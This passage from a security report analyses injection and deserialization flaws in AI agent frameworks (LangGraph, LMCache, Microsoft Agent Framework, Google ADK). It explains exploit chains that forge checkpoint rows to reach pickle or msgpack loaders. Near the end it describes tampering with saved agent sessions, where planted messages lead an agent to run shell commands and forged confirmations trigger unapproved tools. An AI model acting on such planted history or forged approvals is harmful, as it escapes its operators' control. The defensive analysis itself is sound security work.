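where   the metadata field 'FILTER_KEY' matches (value sent separately)
```

Only quotation marks separated the key from the surrounding query. A key containing a quotation mark ended the quoted text early, and SQLite parsed the rest of the key as part of the query. This flaw is CVE-2025-67644.

Porat used the SQL injection to add a row to the query's result. SQL's `UNION` operator appends the results of one query to those of another. The appended query can return fixed values instead of reading from a table, provided there is one for each column. The attacker supplies seven values, including `msgpack` as the type tag and a malicious record as the saved bytes. SQLite returns them as an extra row, which LangGraph can't distinguish from a stored one. LangGraph then passes the tag and bytes to the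 loader, whose msgpack hook calls the function named in the bytes (CVE-2026-28277).

The whole attack can happen in one web request, because `get_state_history()` both runs the query with the user's filter and decodes the returned rows. The attacker doesn't need to save anything first or wait for an agent to resume.

Because the row is invented, the attacker doesn't need to write to the database. Python's SQLite module runs only one statement per call, so the attacker couldn't simply add a second command that writes a row anyway. This also limits the protection that database permissions offer, since the attack would work even if the application opened the database in read-only mode. An investigator who later searched the table for malicious checkpoints would find none. Any trace would be in the web server's logs or in whatever the attacker's code did next.

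The chain works only if the developer hosts LangGraph with an unpatched SQLite checkpointer, offers users a way to retrieve checkpoint history, and lets them choose the filter's keys. An application that fixes the key to `user_id` and accepts only the value isn't vulnerable. In LangChain's example of vulnerable code, reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-67644*, a web endpoint takes both the field name and the search value from the request. Porat doesn't estimate how many applications do this. Tokarev describes SQLite as popular for local deployments and development, which suggests that fewer vulnerable installations are exposed to the internet than LangGraph's download figures might imply.

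LangChain and Tokarev both treated the injection as a data leak. Tokarev describes a hypothetical company where employees can review their own conversations with an HR assistant, and one employee uses a crafted key to retrieve everyone's. LangChain conceded that the flaw could bypass the controls that keep users' data apart, but suggested that it might not give users any new privileges, because people who can choose arbitrary filter keys probably have legitimate access to the database already. That argument is unconvincing for a public application, where choosing a search field is very different from having a database login. The severity score of 7.3 in OSV's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) also reflects a leak, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability. The score doesn't account for an attacker combining the injection with the msgpack flaw.

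The disclosure took almost seven months from the first report to Porat's article:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2025 | Porat reports the SQLite, Redis and msgpack flaws to LangChain |
| 3 December 2025 | Tokarev reports the SQLite flaw |
| 10 December 2025 | LangChain fixes the SQLite flaw in `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 (Tokarev dates this 9 December) |
| 20 February 2026 | LangChain fixes the Redis flaw in `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
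| 5 March 2026 | LangChain changes the msgpack hook in `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 |
| 11 June 2026 | Porat publishes the chain |

The December release checks filter keys before using them, which breaks the chain. The March release adds little further protection because its check only warns by default. An application with default settings therefore depends on the checkpointer having no other injection flaw that lets an attacker add a row.

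Porat found other places where the SQLite and Postgres checkpointers pasted values into queries, such as the maximum number of rows to return. The code declares these values as integers, but Python doesn't enforce type declarations, so text could get through if an application passed it on unchecked. LangChain changed the values to query parameters. It regards the row limit change as extra hardening, because an attack would require the application to ignore the documented type.

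### The managed service, Redis and MongoDB

LangChain's managed cloud service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable to the chain. Porat notes that it runs on PostgreSQL, and LangChain adds that customers couldn't configure their own checkpointers, so no request could reach the faulty SQLite code. Developers who host LangGraph themselves with the Postgres checkpointer also avoid CVE-2025-67644. The protection in both cases comes from using a different checkpointer, since a program can paste a user's text into a PostgreSQL query just as easily as into a SQLite one.

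The Redis counterpart, CVE-2026-27022, has a weaker link to code execution. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026), the checkpointer inserted both keys and values from the filter directly into RediSearch queries, so special characters in either could change what a query matched. Porat calls this SQL injection, but RediSearch is a search system with its own query language. NVD describes the effect as bypassing access controls and doesn't mention running code.

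GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places the Redis flaw in a JavaScript package, whereas the msgpack hook in Porat's chain belongs to LangGraph's Python library. Porat gives the same preconditions for the Redis and SQLite flaws but publishes no example of a Redis query returning an invented checkpoint. On this evidence, the Redis flaw lets an attacker read other people's checkpoints, but code execution through it remains unproven.

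LangGraph's MongoDB checkpointers had related problems later in 2026. In a MongoDB query, a key that begins with a dollar sign is an operator, such as "not equal to". In the JavaScript checkpointer, an attacker could send an object containing an operator in place of a thread ID. The query might then match every thread except the one named, according to the description of CVE-2026-48121 in GCVE's *Langgraphjs*. Before version 1.3.1, this exposed other customers' checkpoints unless the application made sure that IDs were text. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Store-Mongodb package* describes a similar flaw in the filters of the Python checkpointer and store, which CraftedSignal's *NoSQL Operator Injection in LangGraph MongoDB Libraries* (2026) identifies as CVE-2026-55253. The published descriptions cover reading existing records and do not indicate that an attacker can supply new bytes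 to the loader.

### Injection in LangGraph's SQLite store

The SQLite package also contains a store for long-term memory, and its search function had the same flaw as the checkpointer. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8709* attributes the flaw to filter keys that the store pasted into its queries. An attacker who controlled a key could retrieve data meant for others, including any passwords or API keys kept in the store. In an example from Miggo's *CVE-2025-64104*, a search for public documents returns one public document, but a search with a crafted key also returns a private document containing a password.

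CVE-2025-8709 and CVE-2025-64104 are probably two numbers for one flaw, since both concern filters in the SQLite store and list version 2.0.11 as the fix. NVD's *CVE-2025-8709 Detail* attributes the flaw to the handling of comparison operators, while Red Hat attributes it to the filter keys. The fix supports Red Hat's explanation because it added a function that allows only safe characters in those keys, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-8709*.

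That fix could have prevented the Check Point chain if LangChain had also applied it to the checkpointer, which is in the same package and built its queries in nearly the same way. The checkpointer kept inserting unchecked keys into its queries up to version 3.0.0.

The consequences differ because the store and the checkpointer save different things. Store values are plain dictionaries that the store's queries treat as JSON, so a row invented by an attacker should come back as false data rather than as a function call. That data can still mislead an agent, but none of the published descriptions of the store flaw shows code execution.

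### Access needed for each route

The first four rows below show how an attacker's data can reach a loader that rebuilds objects. The last row covers the related query flaws, which have so far exposed only existing data.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Flaw that supplied it | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write to the backend directly | A stolen password, an open database, a writable file or a misconfigured agent tool | None; theft or misconfiguration provides the access | Code execution through the msgpack hook |
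| Get LangGraph to save a marked dictionary | A way to submit a dictionary and get an invalid character into the same state | CVE-2025-64439 | Code execution |
| Get langchain-core to save and reload a marked dictionary | Influence over user data or a model's reply | CVE-2025-68664 (LangGrinch) | Theft of secrets; code execution only if the application later fills in a malicious template |
| Add an invented row to a query result | Control over filter keys in a request for checkpoint history | CVE-2025-67644, combined with CVE-2026-28277 | Code execution |
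| Change which existing records a query returns | Control over filters or, in one MongoDB flaw, checkpoint identifiers | CVE-2026-27022 (Redis), CVE-2026-48121 and CVE-2026-55253 (MongoDB), CVE-2025-8709 and CVE-2025-64104 (SQLite store) | Access to other users' data |

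## Caches: optional, often shared, and once open to pickle

LangGraph's node cache uses the same loader as its checkpointers. Before version 4.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint`, the cache ran that loader with pickle enabled. An attacker who could write to the cache could therefore run code in the agent process through Python's unpickler, without using the JSON or msgpack hook.

### How a cached result replaces a step

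To use the cache, a developer gives the graph a cache backend and attaches a `CachePolicy` to each node whose results should be saved. LangChain's advisory on the pickle flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), gives an example in which a node adds 1 to a number and the cache keeps its results for 120 seconds. When the graph first receives 1, LangGraph hashes the input to get a key, finds no entry under it, runs the node and saves the result, 2. If the graph receives 1 again within two minutes, LangGraph loads the saved 2 and skips the node.

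A checkpoint belongs to one thread, but a cache entry can serve any run in which the node gets the same input. If several agent processes share a cache server, an attacker who alters an entry may be able to run code in every process that loads it. The attacker can overwrite existing entries without working out their keys. The malicious code then runs when the node next receives the matching input, which the attacker may be able to send through the application. Setting entries to expire quickly gives little protection, because someone who can write to a Redis server can also change when they expire.

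### CVE-2026-27794: pickle on by default

LangGraph's caches are subclasses of `BaseCache`. Before version 4.0.0, `BaseCache` created its serializer with `pickle_fallback=True`, an option that the checkpointers left off. The in-memory, Redis and SQLite caches all inherited this setting, so a developer could load pickle data without having chosen to.

LangChain's advisory gives no reason for the difference, but convenience is a likely one. A node can return almost anything, including values msgpack can't encode, such as a Pandas table, and the fallback lets the cache save them.

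An attacker who writes an entry can give it the type tag `pickle`. The attack therefore doesn't require msgpack to fail to encode something, although the advisory's summary could suggest that it does.

Peter Girnus, Demeng Chen and Brandon Niemczyk of the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability research programme, found the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative reported it to LangChain on 9 December 2025 and published its own advisory on 3 March 2026 (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). LangChain had published its advisory on 25 February. Version 4.0.0 fixed the flaw by changing the default to `pickle_fallback=False`.

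That closed the pickle branch, but the cache's default serializer still has the msgpack branch, which is permissive by default. An attacker who can write to the cache should be able to tag an entry `msgpack` and get the same result. LangChain's cache advisory doesn't mention this and recommends only the upgrade. Developers who re-enable the pickle fallback, perhaps to cache Pandas tables, also bring back the original problem.

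### Which deployments meet all three conditions

According to LangChain, the flaw affects an application only if all of these are true:

1. The application enables a cache backend.
2. At least one node opts into caching through `CachePolicy`.
3. An attacker can write to the cache backend.

An agent that only saves checkpoints fails the first two conditions. For agents that do use it, the third depends mostly on where the entries are:

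| Cache | Location of the entries | Who could alter them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `InMemoryCache` | The agent process's own memory | In practice, only code already running in the process |
| `SqliteCache` | A file | Any account or container with permission to write to the file |
| `RedisCache` | A server, usually reached over a network | Any client that can connect and, if the server requires it, log in |

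LangChain's example uses the in-memory cache, which inherited the unsafe default. An outsider has almost no way to exploit it there, because anyone who can change the process's memory already controls the process.

Deployments are most likely to meet all three conditions when several agent processes share a Redis server with other applications or customers. A SQLite cache can also meet them if its file has loose permissions or sits on a volume that several containers can write to. An agent with its own password-protected Redis server on a closed network doesn't meet the third condition unless the password leaks or an attacker takes over a machine that has it.

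The Zero Day Initiative says an attacker needs no authentication, while LangChain scored the severity at 6.6 on the assumption that the attacker has high privileges. These descriptions are partly compatible, because the attacker doesn't need an account in the agent application but does need write access to the cache. On a Redis server with no password, anyone who can connect has that access.

### Why cache servers get less protection

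Losing a cache does little harm, because the application can recompute the results. Operators therefore have less reason to back up a cache, log changes to it or restrict access to it than they do with a customer database. Sharing one cache server among several applications saves money and work, but it can give each application access to the others' entries.

The Redis project says Redis is meant for "trusted clients inside trusted environments", as quoted in Shadowserver's *HIGH*, a description of a report that warns network owners about open Redis servers. Redis doesn't require a password by default. According to Censys (2022), a company that scans the internet, newer versions have a protected mode that makes a server with the default configuration answer only requests from its own machine. The operator has to change that configuration before agents on other machines can use the server.

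Some of the exposed servers Redis looked at in 2020 ran newer versions, and it took this as a sign that administrators had deliberately turned protected mode off without setting a password. But according to SecurityWeek, the official Redis container doesn't require a password, because its makers expect people to run it on internal networks. An operator who starts it with the default settings and opens its port to the internet may never have chosen to go without a password.

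Developers of cache servers also tend to trust anyone who can run commands with the data. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) explains why Valkey, a fork of Redis, has changed what it counts as a vulnerability. The project used to issue a CVE even when a logged-in client could crash the server with a malformed command. It now takes into account that a malicious user who can run commands can usually delete and change data anyway. That is reasonable for a server that only holds data, but LangGraph's cache loader also trusted the data, so anyone who could change an entry on the server could also run code in the agent process.

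### How many Redis servers are open

In October 2025 the security company Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. The figures are in *RediShell*, its article about a flaw in Redis itself. Wiz doesn't explain how it counted the servers, so the figures are best read as rough estimates. Wiz also found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis as a container image.

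An older scan, run by Censys in September 2022, found 205,652 Redis services on the standard port, 6379. Of these, 30,956 (15%) had no authentication. The two shares are similar, but the scans' methods may differ too much to show a trend.

Attackers do write to Redis servers that lack authentication. Censys also checked 31,239 such servers for a key named `backup1`, which a group of attackers was known to create, and found it on 15,526 of them, about half, according to Security Affairs' *Over 39K unauthenticated Redis services on the internet targeted in cryptocurrency campaign*. Censys cautioned that many of these attacks had probably failed. The attackers wanted Redis to write a file that would install cryptocurrency-mining software, which works only if Redis runs under an account that can write to a particular system directory. An attack on LangGraph's cache wouldn't need that permission.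 The attacker would only have to change a cache entry, because the code runs later in the agent process, possibly on another machine.

In September 2026 the security company Hunt.io described tools and logs that the operator of a cryptomining campaign had left in an open directory. According to OffSeq's summary of the findings, *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files*, the operator targeted 12,966 hosts in two runs and compromised 3,562 Redis servers that had no authentication. The servers ran versions from 2.8.17 to 7.2.0, which suggests that the cause was configuration and not a bug in one release.

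These figures cover Redis servers of every kind and don't measure how many hold LangGraph cache entries. Most of these servers probably have nothing to do with agents. Internet scans also miss servers that are open only within a company's network, which Wiz says are more numerous and often have weaker authentication. That internal exposure may matter more for an agent's cache, because an attacker who has taken over any machine on the network could go through the cache into the agent process, which may hold more valuable credentials.

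### Pickle in disk caches

DiskCache, a general-purpose Python library, keeps cached values in a local directory and pickles them by default. OSV's *CVE-2025-69872* (2026) records that someone who can write to that directory can run code when an application reads from the cache. The flaw affects every version up to 5.6.3. As in the attack on LangGraph's cache, the attacker saves a malicious pickle and the application later loads it.

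Ratings for this flaw vary widely. OSV scores it 9.8, for an attacker who works over a network and needs no account. The original disclosure, reproduced in *CVE-2025-69872* (2026), gives 7.3 and describes a local attack by someone with an ordinary account. Tenable's *CVE-2025-69872* (2026) lists 9.8 and a CVSS version 4 score of 7.0, the latter also based on local access. GitHub rates the flaw medium and Red Hat rates it high, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-69872*.

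The local scores fit the usual case better, because DiskCache doesn't open a network port and an attacker has to reach the directory some other way. Whether the flaw belongs in the library is debatable. Pickle's dangers are well documented, but developers are unlikely to expect that reading a cached value can run a command. The flaw matters less when the cache is in a user's private files, since an attacker who can write to those can often change the program itself. It matters more on a shared volume, where several programs or people can write to the data but not to each other's code.

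In March 2026, Debian's *CVE-2025-69872* listed DiskCache as vulnerable in every release it tracked, with no fixed version. Changing the default format would be difficult because DiskCache's users expect to cache any Python object.

Shared storage for machine-learning results has the same problem. ZenML, a framework for machine-learning pipelines, saves the output of each step as an *artifact* that later steps and other users can load. *CVE-2026-68772* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how an attacker with write access to the shared artifact store in version 0.94.6 could replace a saved pickle file and run code on the machine of whoever loaded it next. INCIBE lists a CVSS version 3 score of 8.0. Published scores for this flaw and two others that also depend on write access to saved pickle data range from 6.6 to 9.8.

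### LMCache: pickle over an open socket

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up language model servers such as vLLM. It saves intermediate results that a model computes while reading a prompt, so the server can reuse them when the same text appears again. A critical flaw in it, CVE-2026-105192, also involved pickle, but an attacker didn't need to alter any saved entry.

In LMCache's *multiprocess mode*, the cache runs as a separate server, and the processes that run the model exchange messages with it through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The server didn't require clients to authenticate. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the server unpickled part of one type of message while reading the arguments, before it checked the message's type. An attacker could therefore run code on the server by sending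 one message.

According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the messages were in msgpack, with the pickle data inside an extension type. As in LangGraph, the base format was safe, and the danger came from the function that decoded the extension.

An attacker targeting LangGraph's cache has to write an entry and then wait for an agent to read it, whereas LMCache's server decoded the attacker's message as soon as it arrived. File permissions on the cached data or a password on a storage server behind LMCache would not have stopped the attack, because it never touched the saved data. The attacker's code also ran in the cache server, which may be a different process from the agent.

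By default, the server listened only for connections from its own machine, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process didn't open the port at all. But operators who share a cache among several machines have to make it reachable, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. The official container also ran LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights, so the attacker's code had those rights inside the container.

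Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found the flaw, and JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026 with a score of 9.8. It affected versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, and no fix was available at the time. JFrog advised operators to restrict the port to the local machine or a trusted network. It warned that a firewall reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because any host that could still connect could run code.

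Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw, and OffSeq listed it as available on 16 October. The developers replaced pickle with msgpack restricted to an allowlist of types. They also made the example deployments listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. Because the message format changed, operators probably need to upgrade the cache server and its clients together.

Other software for serving models has had the same flaw. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes a case in SGLang where a ZeroMQ component unpickled data from clients that hadn't logged in. CERT/CC recommends that developers avoid pickle altogether. In LMDeploy, servers send each other requests to free cached data, and NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* records that the receiving server unpickled each request before checking its type.

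## Frameworks that store pickled state: Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK

LangGraph uses pickle only if developers turn it on, but two other agent frameworks have used it by default in their saved state. Microsoft Agent Framework pickles some values in each checkpoint and filters them on loading. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) used to pickle part of every saved conversation. ADK switched to JSON in version 1.22.0 but still supports databases in the old format.

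### Which parts of a Microsoft checkpoint are pickles

Microsoft Agent Framework offers three kinds of checkpoint storage for Python. `InMemoryCheckpointStorage` keeps checkpoints in the agent process, and Microsoft recommends it for tests and short workflows. `FileCheckpointStorage` writes them to a folder on the local disk. `CosmosCheckpointStorage` writes them to Cosmos DB, and Microsoft recommends it for production systems with several processes. All three have the same interface, so a developer can replace one with another without changing the workflow.

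The file and Cosmos DB versions mix JSON and pickle. The framework pickles only the values that JSON can't express, such as dates, and converts the result to base64, an encoding that represents bytes as ordinary text. It then puts this text in a small dictionary with two reserved keys, which appear in a proposed change to the code by moonbox3 (2026), in *Python: adjust checkpoint encoding handling*. In simplified form, the state of a refund workflow might look like this:

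```
{
  "customer": "Alice",
  "attempts": 2,
  "due": {
    "__type__": "datetime:datetime",
    "__pickled__": "(base64 text)"
  }
}
```

With this format, an operator can open the record in Cosmos DB and read the customer's name. But the loader recognises a pickle by its reserved keys, so an attacker with write access should be able to replace "Alice" with a dictionary that has those keys, even if the record contains no pickle.

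### How the restricted unpickler checks names

In March 2026 the framework still checked types only after loading them, which, as Microsoft admitted in its documentation, couldn't stop a malicious checkpoint.

Version 1.0.1, which Microsoft (2026) released on 9 April, moved the check to before the import for file storage. Whenever pickle data names a class or function, Python's unpickler calls a method named `find_class`, which normally imports the module and returns whatever has that name. Microsoft's *restricted unpickler* replaces this method with one that works roughly as follows, with capitals for values from the saved data:

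```
find_class(MODULE, NAME):
    if MODULE:NAME is on the built-in list:           return look_up(MODULE, NAME)
    if MODULE:NAME is on the developer's list:        return look_up(MODULE, NAME)
    if MODULE is in agent_framework or openai.types:  return look_up(MODULE, NAME)
    otherwise:                                        raise an error
```

The built-in list contains types such as dates, decimal numbers, unique identifiers and common collections. The third rule covers the framework's own types and those that OpenAI's Python library uses for requests and replies. None of the rules covers the operating-system function that runs shell commands, so if a pickle refers to it, loading stops before Python looks it up. The unpickler calls `find_class` for every name in the data, so the check also covers names inside nested objects.

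Developers can add their own classes through the `allowed_checkpoint_types` parameter, by giving the module and class name, for example `my_app.models:SafeState`. If a checkpoint contains any other type, loading fails with a `WorkflowCheckpointException`.

This is stricter than LangGraph's default for msgpack. Microsoft accepted that some existing checkpoints would no longer load until developers listed their classes. That was probably easier because version 1.0.0, the first stable release, had come out only a week earlier, on 2 April (Microsoft, 2026).

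Check Point's research may have influenced an earlier change. Shahar Tal, who worked on the research with Porat, said in Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* that Microsoft reworked its whole serialization in response to a finding. He recalled that the new format was "pickle or something like that" and said the finding concerned a version before general release. His account seems to fit a change to pickle before version 1.0.0 better than the filter Microsoft added afterwards. Tal didn't explain how the attack worked, so the interview isn't evidence of an attack on the current format.

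### Cosmos DB storage first shipped without the filter

Version 1.0.1 also added Cosmos DB storage for Python, but without the filter, so its loader would unpickle anything. Developers who upgraded for the better protection did not get it if they followed Microsoft's advice to use Cosmos DB in production.

The two changes probably overlapped. *Python: Add Cosmos DB NoSQL Checkpoint Storage for Python Workflows* (2026) was under review by 25 March, more than two weeks before the release.

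The difference was that the Cosmos DB code called a shared function, `decode_checkpoint_value`, without a list of allowed types. Without that list, the function didn't restrict what it loaded. Microsoft fixed this soon after version 1.0.1 by passing a list that is empty unless the developer adds types to it. An empty list still turns on the filter, which then allows only the built-in and framework types. Developers who use the same function in their own checkpoint storage could easily make the same mistake.

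Microsoft labelled the Cosmos DB change as breaking. In its tests, a date and a set of numbers load without any configuration, while a small application class loads only if the developer has listed it. When an application requests a particular checkpoint or the latest one, a blocked type causes an error. But when it lists a workflow's checkpoints, the storage leaves out any that contain a blocked type and only logs a warning.

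After an upgrade, an application that lists the checkpoints to decide whether there is anything to resume may therefore find none and restart a long workflow from the beginning, perhaps repeating payments or e-mails. The old checkpoints are still in the database and become readable once the developer lists the missing class.

### From "can execute arbitrary code" to "not a security boundary"

Microsoft changed the warnings in its documentation along with the code. In March, its warning about tampered checkpoints ended with "Loading a malicious checkpoint can execute arbitrary code." By the end of April, Microsoft had removed that sentence, kept the rest of the warning, and described the filter as a way to mitigate the risk of code execution. A reader could easily conclude that the filter had solved the problem.

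Microsoft was more cautious in the source code, writing in the change to Cosmos DB storage that the restrictions reduce the risk but "do not make untrusted checkpoints safe to load". It added that allowing more types could increase the risk.

The plainest statement came in June, when chetantoshniwal (2026) described the filter as "defense-in-depth, not a security boundary" in pull request 6295, *docs: clarify checkpoint storage security model*. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.) That means the filter is an extra layer of protection in case another fails, and is not expected to hold against an attacker by itself. In Microsoft's design, the security boundary is the access control on the storage.

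An AI tool, Azure SRE Agent, helped write the text, which the project merged into the framework's documentation on 9 June 2026. The merge changed no code. The new text also tells developers to protect checkpoint storage as carefully as application secrets and database credentials.

### Why `getattr` weakens the filter

Caution is needed because some functions on the built-in list are much more general than those that create a date or a decimal number. The documentation gives the example of `getattr`, a standard Python function that takes an object and a name and returns the part of the object with that name, so `getattr(order, "price")` returns the price of an order.

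Microsoft can't simply block `getattr`, because ordinary pickles use it. Suppose a workflow saves an order's status as an *enum*, a type with a fixed set of named values such as `PAID` and `SHIPPED`. Python may save `PAID` as an instruction to call `getattr` with the status type and the name "PAID". If the filter blocked `getattr`, such checkpoints would no longer load.

An attacker can use the same instruction with a different object and name. `find_class` checks only the names that the pickle looks up in a module. It doesn't check what `getattr` returns, because `getattr` runs after `find_class` has approved it. The attacker can start with an object from the list, use `getattr` to get one of its attributes, and then do the same to the result. Python objects have many connections to the code that created them, so this chain may reach a function that isn't on the list, which the pickle data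 can then call.

Neither chetantoshniwal nor the reviewers published a working chain, and the project has not published one either. The automated review of the pull request confirmed that `getattr` is on the list and cited existing tests in which the filter blocks attempts to run code. The filter therefore stops simple attacks, such as a pickle that names a shell function directly, but a more elaborate pickle could probably get past it.

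Nine days after the merge, moonbox3 proposed closing a different gap, in the rule that approves everything in `agent_framework` and `openai.types`. Those packages include helper functions, which an attacker might call with arguments of their choice. Pickle also accepts dotted names, which Python follows from one object to the next, so a name that starts in an approved module can end at something the module imported from elsewhere.

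The proposal would approve only actual classes in the two packages and reject dotted names, unless the developer has listed the type explicitly. It was still open on 19 June 2026. It would not remove `getattr` from the built-in list, so Microsoft's warning would still apply.

### User data that resembles a pickle

moonbox3's proposal also covers user dictionaries that happen to contain the reserved keys `__pickled__` or `__type__`. The framework would pickle the whole dictionary when saving it, so that it loads unchanged as user data. LangGraph had a similar problem in CVE-2025-64439, where its loader mistook a user's dictionary for a saved object.

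moonbox3 presents this as a way to preserve ordinary values and describes no attack. But the need for the change suggests that the loader could previously have mistaken such a dictionary for one of its own pickles. An attacker who could submit structured data to the workflow might then have supplied a pickle without any write access to the storage. Access control on the storage wouldn't have helped, and the filter would have been the only protection.

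Microsoft's integration with Azure Functions, a service that runs code in response to events such as web requests, lets a workflow pause until a person approves something. The answer then arrives as JSON from outside. Before decoding it, the integration should call `strip_pickle_markers`, which makes any reserved keys in the data harmless. On 13 June, BiswajeetRay7 (2026) proposed in *Python: Defensively strip pickle markers on internal deserialize paths* that this function also be called on internal data, so that safety wouldn't depend on every entry point calling it. BiswajeetRay7 knew of no exploit and described the change as additional hardening.

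### Google ADK: a pickle in every event

ADK calls a conversation a *session* and can save sessions in an SQL database with `DatabaseSessionService`. Each session is a series of events, such as user messages or tool results. An event can carry *actions*, for example changes to the session's state. In v0, the first version of the database format, ADK pickles an event's actions and stores the bytes in one column of the event's row.

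When ADK reads the row, the `DynamicPickleType` class converts the column back into an object. In v0, it passes the bytes to Python's unpickler without filtering them (daridor9, 2026, *security: restrict pickle deserialization in v0 schema and migration tool*). An attacker who can write to the database can replace these bytes and wait for someone to continue the conversation. Unlike in LangGraph, the attacker has no type tag to change, because this column always contains a pickle.

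According to daridor9, the unsafe call affects MySQL, SQLite and Google's cloud database Spanner. Postgres isn't on that list, but it may not be safe either. ADK's *Session database schema migration* describes v0 as a pickle-based format without making an exception for any database, and one of its examples converts a v0 database in Postgres.

Version 1.22.0 introduced the v1 format, which uses JSON. An attacker who can change a v1 row can still put false information into the session, including forged confirmations of tool calls, but can't use the JSON parser to run code.

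### Old databases after the upgrade

Installing version 1.22.0 doesn't convert an existing database. ADK still works with v0 databases, although Google warns that future releases may require v1. To continue a conversation in a v0 database, ADK has to read the existing events and write new ones in the same format, so an application running a recent version of ADK can still create new pickles.

A security check can easily miss this risk because vulnerability scanners usually look at the version of an installed library, while the risk depends on the database format. Two applications with the same version of ADK can have very different risks if one started with an empty v1 database and the other has conversations from before the change.

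Google provides a command, `adk migrate session`, which requires version 1.22.1 or later. It converts each record in the old database and writes the result to a new one. The developer then has to change the application's settings to use the new address. If they forget, the application keeps reading pickles from the old database.

The conversion is itself dangerous if someone has already tampered with the data, because the migration tool has to unpickle the old actions before it can save them as JSON. ADK normally loads a session only when someone needs it, so malicious code stored in an abandoned conversation might never run. The migration tool reads those conversations too, and could trigger the code. It would then run with the permissions of whoever started the migration, possibly an administrator, and with the tool's access to both databases.

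### The proposal to restrict ADK's unpickler

daridor9, who works under the name SPR{K}3 Security Research, reported the problem to Google on 24 April 2026 and opened pull request 5635 on 7 May. The proposal adds a filter similar to Microsoft's. It would approve types from ADK, Google's GenAI library and Pydantic, along with standard Python types. It would block others, including the operating-system functions that run commands. If an old database contained unusual types, an administrator could turn the filter off with an environment variable, and ADK would log a warning.

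The proposal originally covered both the migration tool and normal session loading. By 4 June, Google had fixed the migration tool in its main code, so daridor9 removed it from the proposal. Session loading still had no filter. This gap mattered more for anyone still using v0, because an application loads sessions all the time but usually migrates only once. Nobody in the discussion explained why Google fixed the migration tool first.

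The pull request was still open on 22 June 2026. At a maintainer's request, daridor9 had corrected formatting and type declarations, but no maintainer had approved the change. ADK's automated assistant had recommended approval, which daridor9 cited as an internal endorsement, but the recommendation didn't commit Google to anything. The deadline daridor9 had set for coordinated disclosure was 23 July.

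daridor9 scored the flaw at 9.9 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs only an ordinary account. That is hard to reconcile with the attack described in the pull request, which requires someone to put chosen bytes in the actions column. A normal user of an ADK application doesn't write to that column directly, because ADK creates the pickle itself. The score makes sense if many low-privileged accounts can write to the database, or if another flaw gives users that ability. daridor9 doesn't describe such a flaw in the pull request.

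The proposed filter would be clearly better than none, but daridor9 overstates its protection by writing that it makes migration safe even for untrusted databases. The filter approves whole packages, the kind of rule that moonbox3 wanted to narrow in Microsoft's framework. daridor9 also added support for enums, and Microsoft had to keep `getattr` for values of that kind. Running the migration in an isolated environment with access only to the two databases would be safer.

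### Defaults and trust assumptions compared

The frameworks differ most in how they handle unapproved types by default. Microsoft Agent Framework refuses to load them, LangGraph logs a warning and loads them, and ADK's v0 session loader had no check in June 2026.

| Framework and storage | Saved format | Default restriction | Stated trust assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, files | JSON, with pickles for values JSON can't express | Approved types only, since version 1.0.1 | The storage is trusted and private; the filter is not a security boundary |
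| Microsoft Agent Framework, Cosmos DB | Same as for files | None in version 1.0.1; approved types only after the later fix | Same as for files |
| Google ADK, v0 | Database rows with pickled event actions | None for session loading as of June 2026 | None in the migration guide |
| Google ADK, v1 | JSON | No pickle to restrict | None in the migration guide |
| LangGraph, SQLite and Postgres checkpointers | Msgpack; the loader also accepts older JSON | Any type in msgpack, with a warning if it isn't approved; restricted JSON | Write access to checkpoints is privileged, and an attacker who has it has usually already caused a serious incident |

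## Tampering that works even when the loader is safe

In ADK's JSON-based v1 format, an altered row can't make the loader call a function, but the agent still relies on the saved session when it resumes. The session records what the user asked for, which tool calls a manager approved and what the agent was about to do. If an attacker changes a refund from $50 to $5,000, or adds a customer message asking for the money to go to another account, the agent may issue the altered refund with its own tools and credentials.

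The harm depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only search a product catalogue can't do much, but a coding agent usually has a tool that runs shell commands. An attacker can use a false message in the agent's history to ask it to run one. If the agent complies, the attacker has achieved code execution using only text in a JSON file.

False text usually works only if the model acts on it. But sometimes the framework's own code acts directly on the saved record. Google fixed a flaw of this kind in ADK in 2026.

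### Forged approvals in Google ADK

ADK lets developers require confirmation before a tool runs, as with the `reimburse` tool in its documentation. When the model calls the tool, ADK pauses it and adds an event with its own ID to the session to request confirmation. The answer comes back as another event, which repeats the ID and records whether the person agreed. If they did, the tool runs. The person can answer in ADK's web interface, or another program can send the answer to the ADK server in a web request.

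OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) records that an attacker who could insert or change events in the session history could forge such an answer and so run tools without authorization. ADK failed to check three things:

- whether the tool was registered to the agent that was running
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments in the confirmation matched the original tool call in the history

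Without a comparison of arguments, an attacker could forge a confirmation for $5,000 when the manager approved a reimbursement of $50. Without the other two checks, an attacker could also use the confirmation route to start a tool that never asks for confirmation, or one that the developer had given to a different agent.

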